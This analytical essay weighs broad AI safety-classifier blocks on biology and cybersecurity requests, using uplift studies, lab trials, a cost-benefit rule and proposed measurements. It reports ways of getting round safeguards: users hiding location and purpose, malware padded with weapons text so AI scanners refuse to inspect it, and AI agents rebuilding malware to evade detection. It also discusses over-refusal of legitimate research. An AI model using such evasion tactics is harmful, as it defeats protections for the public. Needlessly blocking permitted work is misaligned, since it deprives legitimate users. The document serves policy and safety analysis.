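The consequences of switching are even more speculative. Developers can look for patterns of misuse in their own records, but they cannot see what people do with models run on their own computers, so a block may push some dangerous activity out of view. It may also send customers, and eventually influence, to companies that take fewer precautions. Honest users who stay may learn to avoid certain words, as two of Fable's early users said they had, which would make their requests look more like an adversary's. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

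Two common complaints about broad blocks are in tension. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* argues that researchers have no adequate substitute for the leading models. SecureBio estimates that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones, and concludes that strict safeguards offer little protection while permissive alternatives exist. Blocked scientists lose a great deal if the substitutes are poor, but then they have little reason to switch. With good substitutes, they can switch easily and lose much less. The quality of the substitutes probably varies by task, so critics who make both complaints need to show that they apply to different tasks.

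### What companies would need to publish

Outsiders can count refusals on test questions, but only the companies can see real traffic. The most useful figures would be the share of harmless requests blocked in each subject and how those blocks are distributed among users. Broad subject categories would be enough if companies worry that more detail would help attackers, and the June tester already got rough figures by subject with 120 questions.

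Independent specialists could also review a random sample of blocked requests and sort them into harmful requests, dual-use work that the company meant to block, requests blocked as a deliberate safety margin, and mistakes. A sample of 1,000 would estimate each category's share to within about three percentage points. The review would show how much of the problem comes from policy and how much from inaccurate classifiers.

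A company could get a fairly direct estimate of the harm a block does by comparing users whose requests score just above its classifier's threshold with users whose requests score just below. The requests in the two groups are nearly the same, but only those above the threshold are blocked. The company could measure how often users in each group go on to finish the task, reword the request or cancel their subscription. These figures would also replace much of the conjecture about users moving elsewhere.

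Any report of these figures should give the date and classifier version, because BioTIER scores moved by up to 28 points within weeks. It should also say how well the same version resisted skilled people trying to get past it, which Anthropic did not publish for its August update.

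## How much harm does blocking prevent?

The harm that blocking prevents must be weighed against the losses to legitimate users, but it is much harder to measure. A simple rule shows how to combine the two and which quantity matters most.

### When a block is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c the cost of blocking a harmless request and L the expected harm from answering a harmful one. Answering a request then costs p × L on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

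p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a needless block costs a user $1 and a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage. If a single answer decides whether the attack happens, then L, the expected damage from answering a harmful request, is $10 billion. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever a request has more than one chance in 10 billion of being harmful, which is true of nearly every biology question. If an answer changes the outcome only once in a million cases, L falls to $10,000 and the cut-off rises to about one in 10,000. A company that thinks one virology question in 100,000 comes from an attacker should block such questions under the first assumption and answer them under the second.

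If each question raises an attacker's chance of success by one in a million, asking 1,000 questions raises it by about one in 1,000. If a successful attack would cause $10 billion of damage, those questions add about $10 million of expected damage.

With fallback, c is only what an honest user loses by getting the weaker model's answer, and L is only the extra harm that the stronger answer would have made possible. L is also small if a blocked adversary can get the same help from another company's model. Anthropic's case for a broad launch relies heavily on the size of the catastrophe, which is therefore not enough to settle the question. Most of the dispute is about how much one answer from the strongest model adds.

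### Biological uplift on paper

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but called this judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

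The planning exercise in which generalist biologists outperformed specialists was its strongest evidence of danger. In a less alarming trial, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic attack using a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least in acquiring and producing the weapon. Every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model overstated how well its designs would work, and some of its errors would have ruined a plan if nobody had caught them.

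In September, Anthropic repeated the generalist exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five new teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The generalists' win in June may have been partly luck, but both exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of a generalist's lack of specialist knowledge. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

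Experts also used Mythos 5.1 to plan attacks and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts in the world could provide.

Independent researchers have found that language models help novices substantially with computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who had no AI on three of four tests. The 2025 models used in the study often did better alone than when novices used them. Nearly 90% of participants said that safeguards gave them little trouble.

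### From the plan to the laboratory

Critics reply that someone with a good plan may still be unable to make a virus. The best evidence for this view comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 novices access to a real laboratory for eight weeks and set them tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models with the safety classifiers turned off, and the rest had only the internet.

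Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

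The result surprised anyone who had looked only at test scores. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, one of the trial's senior authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

A later analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that weak models caused much of the failure. It examined participants' notebooks and chat records for one task, joining pieces of DNA. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces, but only 29 of them used the right pieces with the right method. The others often went wrong because the models had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the laboratory bench may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the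 original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Still, even with the right pieces and method, 17 of the 29 failed in the laboratory.

The strength of that barrier depends on how long an adversary is willing to practise. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that critics fail to separate skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice without supervision needs weeks to learn basic manual techniques and weeks to months to run a procedure reliably, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They say the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills. The trial's participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, or about four full-time weeks, so their failure does not show what someone could do in a year. But if diagnosing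 unfamiliar failures is the hard part, a better model would also help most with that, and no published trial appears to have tested a 2026 model in a laboratory.

### Who might use the help

The US intelligence assessment of state weapons programmes, which Anthropic cites, also warns that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". This is good evidence that adversaries exist, and so that p is above zero, but it is weak evidence about L, because a state programme already employs scientists and might gain less from a chatbot than a small group would. A classifier may not be the main obstacle for a state either. In June, Anthropic wrote that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing it, although the company did not think states were prioritising such attempts.

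Anthropic has also found suspicious users on its own service. In September it described five cases from the previous months that involved dual-use biology. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of it may have been gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Volz describes the users as scientists in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and says that Anthropic could not tell whether their research was legitimate.

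These cases weaken the argument from laboratory skill, since a trained scientist already has that skill. They also show how p can be high. If someone hides their location and purpose while asking about dangerous pathogens, even a 1% chance of harmful intent is 100 times the cut-off in the more relaxed version of the worked example. But the evidence came from the users' behaviour over time, which a company can monitor without blocking everyone else's biology questions.

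### What the fallback model can already do

In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, the fallback model should be clearly worse at dangerous biology. In June it was clearly worse, at least on a test of practical virology questions that includes images. By September, with Opus 5 as the fallback, most of the gap had disappeared. The table gives scores from Anthropic's two system cards, but the columns are not directly comparable because the company changed how it ran the test in between.

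| | Older version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.22 | – |
| Opus 4.8 (fallback in June) | 0.47 | – |
| Opus 5 (fallback since the summer) | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 (same model as Fable 5) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 (same model as Fable 5.1) | – | 0.58 |

Anthropic named Opus 5, not Mythos 5, as the previous best model on a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties. Overall, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be modestly better than both.

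Such tests may miss important differences between the models. Anthropic warns that short automated tasks do not capture general improvements that make research more productive, and LatchBio found analyses in which Opus 5 made mistakes that Fable 5.1 avoided. Opus models have narrower classifiers of their own against weapons work, so an attacker cannot get all the information Opus could provide. The broad block affects the dual-use questions that Opus will answer, and the published scores suggest that Fable adds little on those questions.

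If the two models differ little, a block prevents little harm, but an honest user also loses little in answer quality. These two changes roughly cancel out in the rule, because the cut-off depends on the ratio of c to L. The interruptions, failed jobs and time spent on verification do not shrink, however, so the broad block becomes harder to justify as the fallback model catches up.

### The critics' strongest case

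In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, published in June 2026 while Fable 5 was offline, an anonymous biologist argues against Anthropic's approach. The writer says that all technology is dual-use and that nobody has shown with data that current models enable mass murder more than other technologies do. Outsiders cannot inspect the biosecurity tests that supposedly justify the blocks. The writer did examine a biology benchmark that Anthropic had made available and reports finding several errors within an hour, including mouse data labelled as human.

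The biologist also argues that slow experiments on living systems, not a lack of intelligence, limit biology, because reasoning cannot replace those experiments. Because of Chinese models, restrictions can delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year.

Most of the downloadable models that Reflection tested with BioTIER refused few high-risk prompts. An adversary can also use specialised software instead of a chatbot. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that a drug-discovery system produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours after researchers reversed its aim. It also reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient. Turner, a researcher with about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

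The demand for data is fair. The point about experiments helps critics less than it seems to, because it reduces c as well as L. If slow experiments limit what an attacker can do with a better model, they also limit what a drug company can do with one. The same post says that frontier models could save millions of lives, and it is hard to see why models that powerful would help only honest users. Making a weapon also takes much more than a list of toxic molecules. The list shows that attackers can get some help elsewhere, but not that they can get the help Fable would give.

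### Substitutes and the value of delay

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a company only needs to avoid giving an adversary more help than they could get from downloadable, weakly guarded or stolen models. In August 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included versions of this idea, allowing the companies to weaken safeguards if competitors did not adopt comparable ones.

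This reasoning is sound for one company at a time, but it can go wrong when every company uses it. If three companies offer equally capable models and only two block a request, users can turn to the third, so the two blocks prevent almost no harm. Each of those two companies can then truthfully say that removing its own block would add almost no risk, even though all three could have prevented the harm by blocking the request together.

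A company with a frontier model has no equal competitor for roughly four months, going by SecureBio's estimate of how far the best downloadable models trail. If unguarded access to a new model would add $9 billion of expected harm a year, keeping it from adversaries for four months would prevent about $3 billion of that harm. The lag recurs with each generation, so adversaries always have to use models that are some months behind.

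The value of a four-month delay depends largely on what defenders do with it. Four months is long enough to fix many software flaws but short for developing a vaccine or building a stockpile, so in biology most of the benefit comes from preventing attacks during those months. An adversary with a project of several years loses little by waiting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts of the risk if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

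Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of such an outbreak is 1%, that it would cost $1 trillion, and that people ask AI models a billion biology questions a year. If the models' answers double the risk, they add $10 billion of expected harm a year, or $10 per question. If blocking a question costs $1, blocking them all is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a tenth of the added harm. Blocking might prevent less than that if adversaries can use the fallback model or a competitor's model instead.

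If nearly all the danger lies in 5% of the questions, the expected harm is about $200 for each of those and close to zero for the others. Blocking the dangerous 5% is worthwhile even if it prevents only 0.5% of the harm, while blocking the rest prevents almost none. Once a classifier can identify the dangerous questions despite users' attempts to disguise them, the rule favours blocking only those questions, even for people who take the catastrophe seriously.

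### Why cybersecurity is different

A good answer to a biologist may help to produce a treatment years later, while a programmer who gets a good answer about a software flaw can often fix it the same day, which protects everyone who installs the repair. Needless blocks in cybersecurity therefore harm people other than the user, which makes c larger. If a blocked question would have led to the repair of a flaw with an expected cost of $1,000, and L is $10,000 as before, blocking prevents more harm than it causes only when the request has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful.

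On the other hand, harmful requests are more common and attackers are already using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A criminal group stole login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out attacks this advanced.

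All these attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That may mean Fable's safeguards work, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months. The cases also show that attackers can do serious damage with the kind of model blocked users fall back to, so a broad block on Fable can't prevent harm that attackers can do with Opus.

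The extra danger of the strongest models seems to lie in developing exploits. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, summarises an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits but only incrementally better at finding flaws. Blocking exploit development should therefore prevent much more harm than blocking the search for flaws, and defenders gain most from that search. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 roughly follow this division, though defenders still lose something, because an exploit is often the clearest proof that a flaw needs urgent repair.

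Waiting for approval to use a tool that finds software flaws delays defenders but not attackers. However, such tools also help attackers, particularly once a patch is public. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit flaws before everyone has installed the available patch. Wider access to these tools therefore makes people safer only if they install patches quickly.

Attackers may also be able to use a broad filter against defenders. *Five Things* relays a report that the makers of malicious software packages had filled their code with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that AI security scanners would refuse to examine it. The newsletter's writer could not confirm the report but found it plausible. If it is right, a false positive in biology can let a software attack through, and counting only the biologists who are wrongly blocked would miss that harm.

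### What would settle the dispute

The missing measurement is how much more people can do with the blocked model than without it. For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with one group using a Mythos model without safeguards, another using the current Opus fallback, and a third using the best downloadable model. The tasks could again be harmless but require the same skills as dangerous work. If the Opus group did as well as the Mythos group, the broad block would be preventing little harm. If the Mythos group did far better than both others, the block would be worth keeping until downloadable models caught up.

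Novices are a poor choice for such a trial because so few of them finish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. With biology graduates, they would need only about 100 per group to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. Graduates are also more like the scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases than undergraduates with no laboratory experience are.

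In cybersecurity, researchers could give the same three models to professional attackers and to defenders of the same test systems, then compare how much faster each side worked. Blocking makes sense for tasks where the models speed up attackers more than defenders.

When Anthropic closes an account for misuse, it could check its records to see which of that user's requests Fable blocked and whether Opus then gave the user what they wanted. If Opus usually did, the blocks prevented little harm. Reviewers with security clearance could check both this analysis and the biosecurity tests without publishing dangerous details, which would answer the critics' complaint that they have to take the company's word for it.
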